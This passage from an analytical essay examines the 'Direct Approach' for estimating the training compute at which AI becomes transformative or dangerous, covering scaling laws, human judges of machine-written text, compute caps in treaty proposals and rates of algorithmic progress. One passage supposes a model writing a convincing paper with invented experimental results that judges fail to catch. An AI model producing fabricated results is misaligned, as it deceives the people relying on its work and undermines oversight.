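Later studies give more support to Chinchilla's advice on how to divide compute than to its predictions of loss, which the Direct Approach needs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms the advice. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Chinchilla's formula for loss describes DeepMind's runs well when fitted to all of them. When fitted only to the smaller runs, it predicts the larger ones worse as the gap in compute grows. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a replacement that, on one large set of runs, has about a third of the error of Chinchilla's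 formula when extrapolating to bigger networks. For the farthest extrapolation on that set, it does only slightly better (2.32 against 2.46).

### Whether indistinguishable means competent

So far the calculation is only about how text looks. To connect it to ability, Barnett and Besiroglu assume that indistinguishability implies competence, reasoning that any lack of skill would give the judge a clue. For example, if a model's programs didn't compile, the judge could find out by trying to compile them, so they allow the judge tools and unlimited time.

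"The Direct Approach" illustrates the idea with chess. Suppose a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves on average to tell a model's play from another grandmaster's. Most games end well before that, so the model probably plays at least as well as a grandmaster. But a model could play that well and still be easy to tell apart from a grandmaster, so the result is only an upper bound on the compute needed.

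This argument is most convincing when the judge misses nothing. But by the original formula, fooling an ideal judge for 21,000 tokens would take about 2e46 FLOP, 200,000 times Cotra's evolution anchor. The estimate falls to 1e35 only because it assumes a slowdown of 53, which means the judge fails to use 98% of the evidence. Such a judge could miss something crucial, like one false step in a fluent proof. Assuming a slowdown therefore lowers the estimate but also weakens the inference from indistinguishability to competence.

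A reasonable reply is that much of an ideal judge's evidence would be trivial, such as a slight overuse of commas, and an expert who ignored it could still catch every serious mistake. In that case, the slowdown should be large for trivial clues and close to one for serious errors. The model uses a single number for both, so it cannot represent such an expert.

### Whether the constant term is the entropy of text

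Hoffmann and colleagues write that E "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". Critics object that E is only the loss that one family of networks would approach when trained with one procedure on one mixture of text. If that family cannot represent some pattern in human writing, E will be higher than the true entropy, and a judge could exploit the difference no matter how large the network became.

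If E exceeds the entropy by an amount g, the divergence can never fall below g. By the k-performance formula, a judge with a slowdown of 53 will then recognise the model within about 94/g tokens, whatever its training compute. Even a g of 0.01 nats sets the limit at 9,400 tokens, so no amount of compute would reach the central case of 21,000.

Existing data cannot rule out a gap that small. The central case requires a reducible loss of 0.00445 nats, while the standard error of E in the corrected fit is 0.03, nearly seven times as large. The original and corrected values of E differ by 0.12, and if E were too high by that much, the limit would be about 760 tokens, which is shorter than most blog posts.

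Limited context is another reason to expect a gap. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in many kinds of text, each character becomes easier to predict as a model is given more of the preceding text, up to at least 10,000 characters. A network with a shorter context will miss some of the patterns that make this possible, however many parameters it has.

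The problem probably lies with DeepMind's particular networks and not with the method, because a broad enough family of networks should converge on the true entropy. But researchers would have to measure a new scaling law for that broader family, and A, B, α and β would change along with E. Researchers also can't yet check E against an independent figure. According to *Know Your Limits* (2025), accurate estimates of the entropy of language from this type of model are currently computationally infeasible.

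The mixture of text matters too. DeepMind trained mostly on web pages, books and news, while the Direct Approach applies the result to scientific papers. Chinchilla's loss was 0.50 bits per byte on biomedical papers but 1.03 on chat logs, so one set of constants is unlikely to suit both. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best split between parameters and tokens was nearly the same for computer code as for ordinary text. This is mildly encouraging, but it is again evidence about the split, not the loss.

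### Sempere's review and the experiments that would help

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster whom Barnett and Besiroglu thank for comments, reviewed the approach mostly favourably in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023). He found it elegant, wondered why Open Philanthropy's earlier reports hadn't thought of it, and recommended publication. He expected most of the uncertainty to come from whether the scaling laws would continue to hold, and noted that a formula with so many adjustable constants can be made to fit many things. He thought that describing the result as a conditional forecast of an upper bound would make its status clearer.

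Sempere also examined the smaller assumptions. He suspected that texts containing new scientific discoveries might not be ergodic, though he said he hadn't thought about this much. That would be a problem for a method that uses scientific papers as its standard, because a paper's value lies in what earlier papers did not contain. He also pointed out that a judge's certainty may jump far past the stopping point if the model makes rare but obvious mistakes, as when an image generator draws bad hands. He didn't expect this to make the estimate much less accurate, but the example of one impossible token in a thousand suggests he underestimated the effect, since the formula there overstates the required reading almost a hundredfold.

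The slowdown factor annoyed Sempere most. A judge who always updates too slowly could notice the habit and correct it, but Sempere thought people probably also misread the direction of some evidence. A judge who misreads the direction of 49% of the clues drifts towards the truth about as slowly, on average, as one with a slowdown of 53. But if the misreading judge takes every clue at full strength, random swings will soon carry them to 90% confidence, and they will be right only about 51% of the time.

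Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to test whether the slowdown is constant. Volunteers would uncover a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it, with rewards for both speed and accuracy. Researchers would then compare the number of words the volunteers needed with the number an ideal judge would need, and repeat the test with several models to see whether the ratio changes.

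Such a measurement would help even if nobody knew the slowdown factor separately. If volunteers needed 400 tokens to recognise Chinchilla, the slowdown would cancel out, and a k-performance of 21,000 would require a reducible loss about 53 times smaller than Chinchilla's. The estimate would be 8e34 FLOP with the original constants and 3e33 FLOP with the corrected ones, a difference of a factor of 30 instead of a factor of 400.

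They also suggested testing the method on noughts and crosses, chess and Go, by comparing its estimate of the compute that is enough for human-level play with the compute actual programs used. This would test the choice of required length, which they considered an even larger source of uncertainty than the scaling law.

Neither proposal appears to have led to published results. Barnett and Besiroglu wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet tested the method empirically. For its later interactive model, Epoch AI still took both inputs from an internal poll and noted the lack of reliable data on how quickly trained judges work. In 2024 Convergence Analysis still recommended tests to determine these inputs.

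The nearest published work seems to be *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), which describes five experiments using increasingly deceptive machine-written articles. In each one, people judged 30 whole articles by humans and 30 by language models. The results show how often people are right, but the formula uses the number of words they need to tell the difference, which the experiments didn't measure.

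## Applying the Direct Approach to a dangerous capability

Barnett and Besiroglu describe the Direct Approach as task-agnostic. In theory, it applies to any task whose output a model generates by predicting each piece from the ones before it. Applying it to a dangerous capability would require choosing the length of text that counts as doing the task, finding a judge who knows the field, collecting expert work for the model to imitate, and fitting a scaling law to that work. AI research comes close to meeting all four requirements. The cases of the novice with a biological weapon, the company network and the biological design model each fail to meet at least one.

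### How much text counts as doing the task

Barnett and Besiroglu accept that each task needs its own required length, and that for many tasks intuition may be the only guide. But the result is very sensitive to that intuition. If the slowdown factor stays at 53 and the required length falls from 21,000 tokens to 1,000, the calculation becomes:

- reducible loss needed: 1.76 × 53.4 / 1,000 ≈ 0.094 nats per token
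- C/6 = (814 / 0.094)^6.513 ≈ 4.4e25
- training compute: C ≈ 2.7e26 FLOP

Shortening the text 21-fold lowers the estimate of 1.1e35 FLOP by a factor of about 400 million. The table gives estimates for other lengths, with the slowdown still at 53. The lengths are rough guesses, except for Epoch AI's figures of 5,600 and 21,000 tokens.

| What counts as doing the task | Tokens | FLOP, original constants | FLOP, corrected constants |
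|---|---|---|---|
| One command and the reason for it | 100 | 8e19 | 3e19 |
| An answer to one practical question | 300 | 1e23 | 1e22 |
| A short program | 1,000 | 3e26 | 1e25 |
| A scientific paper | 5,600 | 2e31 | 2e29 |
| The midpoint of Epoch's staff guesses | 21,000 | 1e35 | 3e32 |
| The full record of a long break-in | 100,000 | 3e39 | 2e36 |

Under the original formula, MIRI's proposed cap of 1e24 FLOP corresponds to a required length of about 420 tokens (one page of text), and Aguirre's proposed cap of 1e27 FLOP to about 1,200 tokens (three pages). The required length roughly triples when compute increases a thousandfold.

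A network attack could go in almost any row, a problem Barnett and Besiroglu's chess example avoids because a game has a definite end. An attacker can abandon a failed attempt and start again, so a model that is reliable only over short stretches may still break into the network eventually.

The length of a text is also a poor guide to how hard it was to produce. An exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw, might be a few dozen lines long but take an expert weeks to find. The exploit alone corresponds to roughly the 1,000-token row. Including the search could raise that to the 100,000-token row, but people don't write down most of what they think while searching.

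One reasonable rule would be to use the longest stretch of work in which a mistake can go unnoticed. The length would be short for hacking, where a bad command usually fails at once, and much longer for a novice's weapon project, where an error in the first week might not show up for months. This rule gives people a basis other than taste for debating the length, but nobody has measured these stretches, and a threefold error in the length still moves the estimate by about three orders of magnitude.

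A biological design model has more natural units, since a protein has a definite length, often a few hundred amino acids. But the formula's constants describe ordinary text, so converting a length in amino acids into FLOP requires first fitting a scaling law to protein sequences.

### Whether the slowdown factor carries over

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the slowdown factor varies enormously rather than being a fixed property of human readers, and that in some cases no such factor exists. A value measured on magazine articles therefore may not apply to network attacks.

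Some of the evidence comes from versions of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which an interrogator chats by text with a person and a program and tries to identify the person. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a large recent version by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character, but only 36% of the time without those instructions. The training compute was the same in both conditions, but a few lines of instructions changed how distinguishable the model was from a person, and the Direct Approach has no term for them.

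Bergen thinks the models won by making humanlike mistakes, not by showing knowledge. This is a problem for inferring competence from indistinguishability, because such mistakes help a model pass the test but would hurt it in a laboratory.

The formula predicts that more text helps the judge, and some results agree. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) removed the time limit and ran 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and only one interrogator got it wrong. They also discuss a 15-minute replication of Jones and Bergen's study, in which interrogators correctly identified GPT-5, playing a character, in 41% of games. In the five-minute games, interrogators had correctly identified GPT-4.5 24% or 31% of the time, depending on the group of participants. Both the length and the model changed in these comparisons, so they are only suggestive.

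*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) examined length more directly, using 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games. It found no simple relationship between conversation length and how often judges were right. The original interrogators had chosen correctly in 54.6% of the pairs. Claude Opus 4.6, reading the transcripts, was right in 77.9%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, was right in 89.4%.

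When the program had instructions to play a character, the interrogators' accuracy fell from 68.5% to 39.9%. A slow judge who weighs the evidence correctly should never do worse than a coin toss, so these interrogators were taking some of the clues as evidence for the wrong answer, as Sempere suspected people might. More text of the same sort could have made them surer of that answer, and no positive slowdown factor describes that effect.

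Accuracy also varies between fields. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviews 30 studies of whether people can recognise AI-generated content. Surgeons judging 2,500-word manuscripts in their own specialty were right 54% of the time, and security professionals judging phishing material were right 57%. Two people who rate applications to a physical therapy programme scored 97% and 99% on personal statements. The samples are small (20 surgeons and 21 security professionals), and the texts differ in length and in the model that wrote them, so the review can't isolate the effect of the field.

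*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* allows a cleaner comparison because two groups read the same 60 articles. Five people who often used language models for writing caught 92.7% of the machine-written articles and wrongly flagged 4% of the human-written ones. Four people without that experience caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged about 52%.

These rates can be turned into a rough amount of evidence. For a judge who notices only some of the clues but weighs those correctly, and if the clues are many, small and independent,

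evidence per article ≈ ½ × [z(caught) − z(wrongly flagged)]²

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. The experienced readers extracted about 5.1 nats per article, so they could have reached 90% confidence after about a third of it. The inexperienced readers extracted about 0.007 nats and would have needed some 250 articles.

That is a 700-fold difference in slowdown between people reading the same text. Much of it could be luck, since the second group's results were barely distinguishable from guessing, but a difference of about fiftyfold remains even after a generous allowance for sampling error. With the original constants, a fiftyfold change in slowdown moves the compute estimate by 11 orders of magnitude, and the sharper judge gives the higher estimate.

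The factor also varies for a single person. One of the five experienced readers caught at least 87% of the machine-written articles in each of the first three experiments. The same reader then caught 17% of the articles written by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none after the researchers instructed o1-pro to write more like a human.

### Telling a working plan from a plausible one

The experienced readers relied most on vocabulary, such as "vibrant" and "crucial", and on formulaic structure to spot machine-written articles. These features have little to do with whether an article is right. For a dangerous capability, the judge has to notice whether a plan would work, and skill at spotting machine-written text doesn't ensure that a reader can do this.

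Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, asked four physicists to judge 32 one-page research plans, eight written by human researchers and 24 by chatbots. The physicists correctly identified 79% of the chatbots' plans and 72% of the human ones, yet rated the two groups almost identically for quality, at about 3.5 out of 5. Two newer AI models identified all 32 correctly and rated the chatbots' plans about a point higher than the human ones.

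Nobody carried out any of the plans, so we cannot know whether the physicists were right to rate them equally or missed flaws that would have appeared in the first month of work. Their clues included some that concerned quality, such as unrealistic timelines, and some that did not, such as a suspiciously tidy structure.

*Science or Slop?* (2026) is more encouraging for the Direct Approach. It looks for patterns across whole scientific papers, including how often one section refers to another. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of human papers, the cross-reference measure alone detected 65% of the AI-generated ones, while Binoculars, a standard detector, detected 24%. The broader set of patterns also correlated with human reviewers' ratings of soundness and contribution. So some of the signs that a long text is machine-written are real weaknesses in the work, as Barnett and Besiroglu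 assume, and a judge reading only a few paragraphs would miss them.

A program can be obviously machine-written and still run perfectly, so the two judgements are completely separate for computer code. Nirob (2026), in *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, used simple features of style and structure to tell machine-written code from human code, and scored 0.995 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) finds that using blank space alone scores only 0.60 on that scale, and that standardising all the formatting lowers its own detector's performance by just 3.5 points, so the difference goes well beyond layout. Under the formula, however, code this easy to recognise should be far from expert level.

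Barnett and Besiroglu would let the judge use tools. For hacking, the obvious tool is a test network, where the judge can run the attack and see whether it gets in. This removes most of the difficulty with slowdown, but also the reason for using the Direct Approach, because the test measures the ability itself and it no longer matters whether the attack looks human.

No such test is available for a novice trying to build a biological weapon. A specialist can compare a plan with published knowledge, but the errors most likely to matter are practical ones that appear only in the laboratory. A responsible judge can't build the weapon to find them. A model that fools this judge may have learned only to write plans that look right to virologists.

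### Expert work to imitate

Barnett and Besiroglu use the code on GitHub as their example of work for a model to imitate. They conclude that a model has learned to program, at least in a functional sense, if it can produce long, original projects that resemble those on GitHub in every relevant respect, including whether they compile. This is persuasive for ordinary software, which has millions of examples that include both the finished work and its history.

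Hacking is only partly documented in public. People publish exploits and accounts of training exercises, but these usually leave out failed attempts, and successful intruders rarely publish anything. AI researchers publish plenty of papers and code, but these also usually leave out abandoned ideas. A model trained to match the published record learns what finished work looks like, but not necessarily how to produce it.

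Even less has been written about biological weapons, and governments keep much of it secret. Someone would have to collect expert writing on these weapons to measure the loss on it, and train a series of models on that collection to fit a scaling law. Both the collection and the models would be dangerous, which seems to me reason enough not to apply the method properly to biological weapons.

Even less sensitive subjects have too little text. The 1,000-token estimate is for a model trained on about 90 trillion tokens with the original constants, or 5 trillion with the corrected ones. No specialised field has produced nearly that much, so the model would have to learn mostly from general text, and the scaling law would again describe general text.

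Protein sequences are plentiful, but evolution produced them. A design model whose sequences nobody could distinguish from natural ones would have learned what natural proteins look like. The worrying ability is to propose a sequence with a property that natural proteins lack, and success at that might make the sequence easier to distinguish from natural ones.

### A rare skill and the average loss

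Expert writing about a dangerous skill makes up a tiny share of ordinary text. Suppose that one token in a million comes from expert writing about a particular kind of attack, and that a model predicts those tokens badly, with a divergence of 3 nats on each. This adds 0.000003 nats to the model's average loss. The central case of the Direct Approach allows a reducible loss of 0.00445 nats, more than a thousand times as much, so a model could meet that standard without having learned anything about the attack.

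On the same numbers, with a slowdown of 53, a judge reading random text would need about 30 million tokens to recognise the model from this weakness alone. A judge who asked about the attack would need only about 30 tokens. The formula assumes the judge reads random text, but anyone assessing a danger would ask about it directly.

Measuring the loss only on text about the attack would fix this, but the general scaling law doesn't predict that loss. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier experiments on how particular skills change with scale. On BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, performance on some tasks jumped suddenly as models grew. David Owen (2024) found that compute predicted average performance on BIG-bench but not performance on individual tasks. A skill can therefore show no improvement while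 the overall loss falls, and then improve quickly.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that such jumps depend heavily on how researchers score the task. For example, a model that gets each step of a 100-step task right 95% of the time completes the whole task in 0.6% of attempts. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. Counting only complete successes can therefore make a smooth improvement in per-step reliability look like a sudden jump.

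A compute cap should be based on complete success, since a half-finished break-in is much less dangerous. Schaeffer's argument therefore doesn't make the jump harmless, but it suggests that researchers could predict one by measuring how reliably models carry out single steps and extrapolating that reliability. They would still have to know which steps the task requires and whether a model can recover from a mistake.

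Pimpale and colleagues cite a finding by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores between models. If most skills rise and fall with one general ability, the average loss could still be a decent proxy for a dangerous skill, even though almost none of the text concerns that skill. I find this plausible for a model that coaches a beginner, because such a model mostly needs to read, reason and explain. It is less reassuring for a narrow model, because someone trying to stay under a cap would look for the skills that depend least on general ability.

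### Beginners, superhuman feats and reinforcement learning

Barnett and Besiroglu assume that the target is a model as good as a human expert. A beginner may need much less help than an expert could give, and the text that helps them could be stiff, repetitive and recognisable as machine-written within a sentence. The compute needed to imitate an expert would then greatly overestimate the compute needed to help a beginner.

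The estimate might also fail as an upper bound. Uplift depends on what the beginner achieves, and comparing texts does not measure that. If the beginner lacks hands-on skill, even a real virologist advising by text might not get the project to work, and a perfect imitation of that virologist would do no better. The estimate is an upper bound on uplift only if a human expert limited to the same messages could provide that uplift.

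The Direct Approach estimates the compute at which a model matches human work, which may instead be too little for a dangerous capability that requires superhuman skill. Raising the required length makes a model a closer copy of human experts, but does not make it better than they are. If no person has performed the feat, the model has no human record of success to copy.

Imitation could still lead indirectly to abilities beyond those of human experts. Thousands of copies of a model that writes exactly like a skilled attacker could work without rest and much faster than a person, and might find flaws that no human team would have had time to find. The compute used to run those copies belongs to E, the effort after training, which the Direct Approach does not count. At best, the method could estimate only the training compute for a single expert-level copy.

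Current training methods further weaken the link between loss and skill. Pretraining teaches a model to predict human text, but reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to success, including steps that no person would write. A model that discovers a better way to search for security flaws becomes more capable but also easier to distinguish from a human expert, and its loss on human text may even rise.

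The estimate can still be an upper bound, but a recent model's loss, or how easily people can tell its writing from a human's, is weak evidence of how close the model is to a dangerous skill.

### Replacing AI safety researchers

MIRI's objection that loss is meaningless in itself still applies here. The Direct Approach links loss to real-world capability through the judge, and that link is weak when judges respond to style or to a well-played character.

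Some people who work on AI safety have nevertheless proposed using the method to get a rough upper bound on the effective compute needed to replace AI safety researchers. This is one of the more favourable applications because the AI would replace people instead of helping them, most of its output would be text and code, and there are many published examples to imitate. The length of a scientific paper is also a natural length to use, and it gives an estimate of 2e29 or 2e31 FLOP, depending on the constants.

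A model could write a convincing paper with invented experimental results, and a judge would have to run the experiments to detect this. Barnett and Besiroglu's judge has unlimited time and could do this, but the formula's single slowdown factor can't represent a judge who catches every false result and ignores trivial clues.

The proposal also calls for stronger evidence, such as scaling laws for tests of automated safety research. These tests would replace most of what the judge does in the Direct Approach.

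### Fitting test scores to compute

The alternative is to leave out loss and judges and relate compute to test scores. The simplest version that Pimpale and colleagues tried is

score = σ(a × log C + b)

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and a and b are constants that they fitted to existing models. Choosing a score that counts as dangerous and solving for C gives an estimate of the training compute. The formula needs no brain, horizon or required length.

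They compared six methods of predicting benchmark scores. Two predicted a score directly from either compute or a model's release date. The other four used compute or release date to predict a measure of general ability, then predicted the score from that measure. The measure was either the common factor behind scores on many benchmarks or a rating based on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers. They tested each method by fitting it to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks.

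| Route to the score | Typical error from compute | Typical error from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through the common factor | 0.105 | 0.082 |
| Through people's votes | 0.197 | 0.095 |

The errors are on a scale from 0 to 1 and apply to the small number of models that were best at each point. Some of the tests covered only two months of new releases, so they provide little evidence about longer extrapolations.

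These errors are small by the standards of the Direct Approach. Suppose a score rises from 10% to 90% over two orders of magnitude of compute. Near the middle of the curve, an error of 0.12 in the score corresponds to a factor of about 1.7 in FLOP. An attacker may need only one success in fifty attempts, but the curve is almost flat at that success rate, so the same error corresponds to more than an order of magnitude in FLOP.

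The fit also has to hold E fixed. With a simple set of tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while the best public system using the same model solved 62.2%. Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for weak and strong setups of this kind, but they counted only pretraining FLOP, leaving out later training and the compute a model uses while working on a problem.

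The final forecasts used release dates instead of compute, because most leading developers no longer publish their training FLOP. Release dates are sensible for predicting when models will reach a given score, but they are not much use for setting a compute cap. Release date is a proxy for both larger training runs and better algorithms, and a treaty would stop one or both of them from following the old trend. Treaty drafters therefore can't use a fit to release dates to estimate what a model trained with 1e24 FLOP would score.

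Whitfill and colleagues' model of METR's time horizons has the same problem. Separating the effects of compute and algorithms would require training models with the same methods at several levels of compute, then testing them all with the same tools on tasks that resemble the dangerous activity. Developers can do this for hacking because they can measure success on a test network. For biological weapons, they would have to use safer substitute tasks, and the fit would then predict scores on those substitutes.

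Any such fit also holds only while algorithms and data stay fixed. MIRI suggests that solid predictions might become possible during a halt, if progress on algorithms and data had visibly stopped, but treaty drafters would have to choose the first cap without such predictions.

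## Upper bounds, floors and the algorithms they assume

Cotra's forecast and Barnett and Besiroglu's forecast mostly estimate how much compute would be enough. Such an estimate can work well in a forecast and still be far too high for a cap.

### Sufficient compute and necessary compute

Barnett and Besiroglu describe their result as a distribution over the *maximum* compute required, because imitating an expert is sufficient for competence but, as their Go example shows, not necessary. The danger-onset compute, C\*, is therefore at most the compute that imitation takes, and the method gives no lower bound. A cap at their central estimate of 1e35 FLOP would not rule out any training run that anyone could afford.

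Epoch AI tries to correct for this in its interactive version of the model by moving every value in the distribution towards 1e25 FLOP. The central estimate drops from 1e35 to about 1.5e32 FLOP, which is about seven orders of magnitude above 1e25 instead of ten. This doesn't strengthen the case for a low cap, because the probability below 1e25 FLOP stays the same and the values in that range rise. A requirement of 1e22 FLOP, for example, becomes 7e22.

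The low end of the distribution is more useful for setting a cap than the middle. If the slowdown factor and the required length are independent and lognormal, the staff's guesses imply a 6% chance that the upper bound is below 1e24 FLOP and a 12% chance that it is below 1e27 FLOP. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, the chances are 8% and 18%. Because these are chances for an upper bound, the chance that the true requirement is below each figure must be at least as high. The percentages are for transformative AI. Barnett and Besiroglu adjust their distribution to account for the fact that no past training run has produced transformative AI, but these percentages leave out that adjustment. They treat its arrival as a random event that becomes more likely as training runs grow, because cutting off everything below the largest past run would have left an abrupt jump in the distribution.

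Most of the biological anchors are also closer to upper bounds than to floors. Rerunning evolution would presumably produce intelligence, and so might training a brain-sized network on trials lasting a year, but both are wasteful methods. Cotra meant her weights to describe the least compute that would suffice, but her reasons for thinking each amount would work are much stronger than any reason for thinking less would fail. Even the lifetime anchor, the lowest of the six, has a median of 1e28 FLOP after her adjustments, ten times Aguirre's proposed cap.

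### A human lifetime as a floor

Without those adjustments the lifetime anchor is 1e24 FLOP, and some people treat that as the level to which requirements will eventually sink. Matthew Barnett, co-author of the Direct Approach, does so in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023). He argues that a permanent ban on advanced AI would need extremely intrusive enforcement, because it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 1e24 FLOP, which then cost around a million dollars. The argument needs five premises:

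1. A brain does useful work equivalent to about 1e15 FLOP/s.
2. Growing up and learning a profession takes about a billion seconds.
3. People learn most of what makes them capable in that time, and inherit little of it.
4. Computer chips can run a learning algorithm as good as the brain's for a similar number of FLOP.
5. Researchers will eventually find such an algorithm.

Strictly speaking, the conclusion is another upper bound. It applies to the best algorithms anyone could find, while Cotra's other anchors assume those of 2020. Barnett sees no reason why the compute required could not fall below the brain's, since brains did not evolve to be cheap to produce in an industrial economy. A narrow skill could certainly need less. AlphaGo, for example, learned Go with 5e20 operations.

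The first premise is uncertain in both directions. Steven Byrnes, who writes about brain-like AI, thinks that 1e14 FLOP/s, about the speed of an Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming card, would be more than enough to *run* an AI that does science as well as John von Neumann. He starts with 1e13 to 1e14 signals crossing synapses each second and allows one FLOP for each, where Carlsmith allowed up to 100. He also expects a large reduction because a programmer can implement what the neurons accomplish without simulating them, just as a computer can multiply two numbers without simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator.

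At that rate, a lifetime takes 1e23 FLOP, which a hundred gaming cards could perform in four or five months. But a figure for running a trained system may not apply to training it. Davidad, another AI researcher, estimates about 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, partly because learning seems to involve complicated chemistry inside the cells. That would make a lifetime 1e26 FLOP. Cannell objects that chips reach their advertised speeds only on dense blocks of numbers, while the brain's connections are sparse. Cannell estimates that running a brain model on such chips would take about 1e17 FLOP/s.

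One objection to the third premise is that evolution shaped the newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years, so the 1e24 FLOP may cover only the last stage of a much longer training run. Barnett replies that the genome is too small to store the results of much training. Only part of its 750 million bytes concerns the brain, and only a tiny part of that differs between people and chimpanzees.

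This reply limits how much knowledge a baby can inherit, but not the computation that went into finding it. A short recipe for an excellent learner could have taken 1e41 FLOP of trial and error to discover. That computation matters less for a cap than it might seem, because researchers might find the recipe through theory, neuroscience or many small experiments, each under the cap. Once someone publishes it, every later training run needs only the lifetime's compute. In the definition of danger-onset compute, evolution's contribution would then belong to A, the algorithms and data, not C. So the objection is a good reason to expect a long wait for the algorithm, but a weaker reason to reject the figure.

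Progress towards the fifth premise is hard to see. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) doubts that models have become much better in recent years at learning from each example, and attributes their progress mainly to broader and better data. However, the brain's advantage is that it needs fewer examples, while the premise concerns FLOP. GPT-3 trained on at least a hundred lifetimes' worth of text using 3e23 FLOP, only about a third of a lifetime's compute, so it did hundreds of times less computation per word than a person does.

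Even if all five premises hold, they don't establish how long the fall in required training compute would take. Falling from Cotra's median of 3e34 FLOP to 1e24 FLOP would take about 90 years if each year algorithms became 30% more efficient, 22 years if they became three times as efficient, and 10 or 11 years if they became ten times as efficient.

### The parameter that made Cotra's forecast late

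Cotra assumed roughly the slowest of those rates. She began with a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown (2020), who retrained image-recognition networks dating from 2012 to 2019 to see how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading network of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Software for a standard kind of optimisation problem had improved at a similar pace.

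She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can tune their methods to a benchmark but not to a model that nobody has trained. For the lifetime anchor, she assumed that the compute requirement halves every three and a half years but falls by at most two orders of magnitude by 2100, from 1e28 to 1e26 FLOP. In her model, training therefore never becomes as efficient as a child's learning. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

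Astral Codex Ten compares Cotra's assumptions with later data, using John Crox's 2025 assessment of Davidson's extension of her model. Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, while Epoch later estimated about 200%, a tripling each year. Effective compute, which also counts spending, chip prices and the length of training runs, grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the forecasts. Algorithms account for about three quarters of that gap, measured in orders of magnitude. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030.

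*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* blames the choice of evidence, because by 2019 matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the obvious improvements, while the most advanced systems still had plenty of room to improve. It also agrees with Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research that Cotra made the whole forecast too confident by entering algorithmic progress as a single number instead of a range.

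The same mistake would be worse in a treaty. Suppose its drafters cap training compute at a tenth of the level they consider dangerous. That margin would last almost nine years if algorithmic efficiency grew 30% a year, but only about two if it tripled every year.

### How quickly the requirement falls

The tripling comes from Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), who compared 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their result more precisely: the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the rate at two to six times a year. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates of three to 60 times a year.

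Part of the spread comes from combining two kinds of algorithmic progress, which Scher, who led the writing of MIRI's draft treaty, separates in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025). Frontier progress is the extent to which better algorithms improve what the best models can do. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed for an existing ability falls after a model first reaches it. Catch-up can be faster because later developers know that the ability is possible and can train on the output of models that already have it. The catch-up rate is the one that matters for a compute cap meant to keep a known dangerous ability from spreading.

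To measure catch-up, Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and chose several scores on a broad index of tests. For each score, Scher fitted a line through the models that had each set a new low for the compute used to reach it. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of 57-fold. The rates for individual scores ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, and a critic in the comments thought this suggested the method was unreliable. The critic also suspected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, but withdrew that point after Scher removed them and still got a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 44-fold. The critic predicted that one model's score could be matched a year later with about a thirteenth of the compute.

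Such rates would exceed the progress that MIRI's safety margin allowed for. MIRI expected the treaty to take one or two years. With 16-fold progress each year, a run at its 1e24 FLOP limit would then be equivalent to one of 1.6e25 to 2.6e26 FLOP at the time of drafting, rather than the 3e24 to 9e24 FLOP it had assumed. Scher's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold progress, with an 80% interval of two-fold to 200-fold.

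### Gains that depend on scale

Other researchers have looked for the improvements behind these rates and found surprisingly few. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They trained small networks with and without the period's main innovations. Most cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, the innovations made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

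Most of the missing gain seems to come from the Transformer, the network design of 2017 behind today's language models. The gap between it and the older LSTM design widens with scale. To reach a fairly poor loss, a Transformer needed about an eighth of the compute that an LSTM did, but to reach a better one it needed only about a 29th. They extrapolated this trend to the compute of leading models in 2023, about 1.3e22 FLOP:

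- replacing LSTMs with early Transformers: 352-fold
- dividing compute better between parameters and data, as Chinchilla did: 3.7-fold
- everything else they counted: 2.6-fold
- total: about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year

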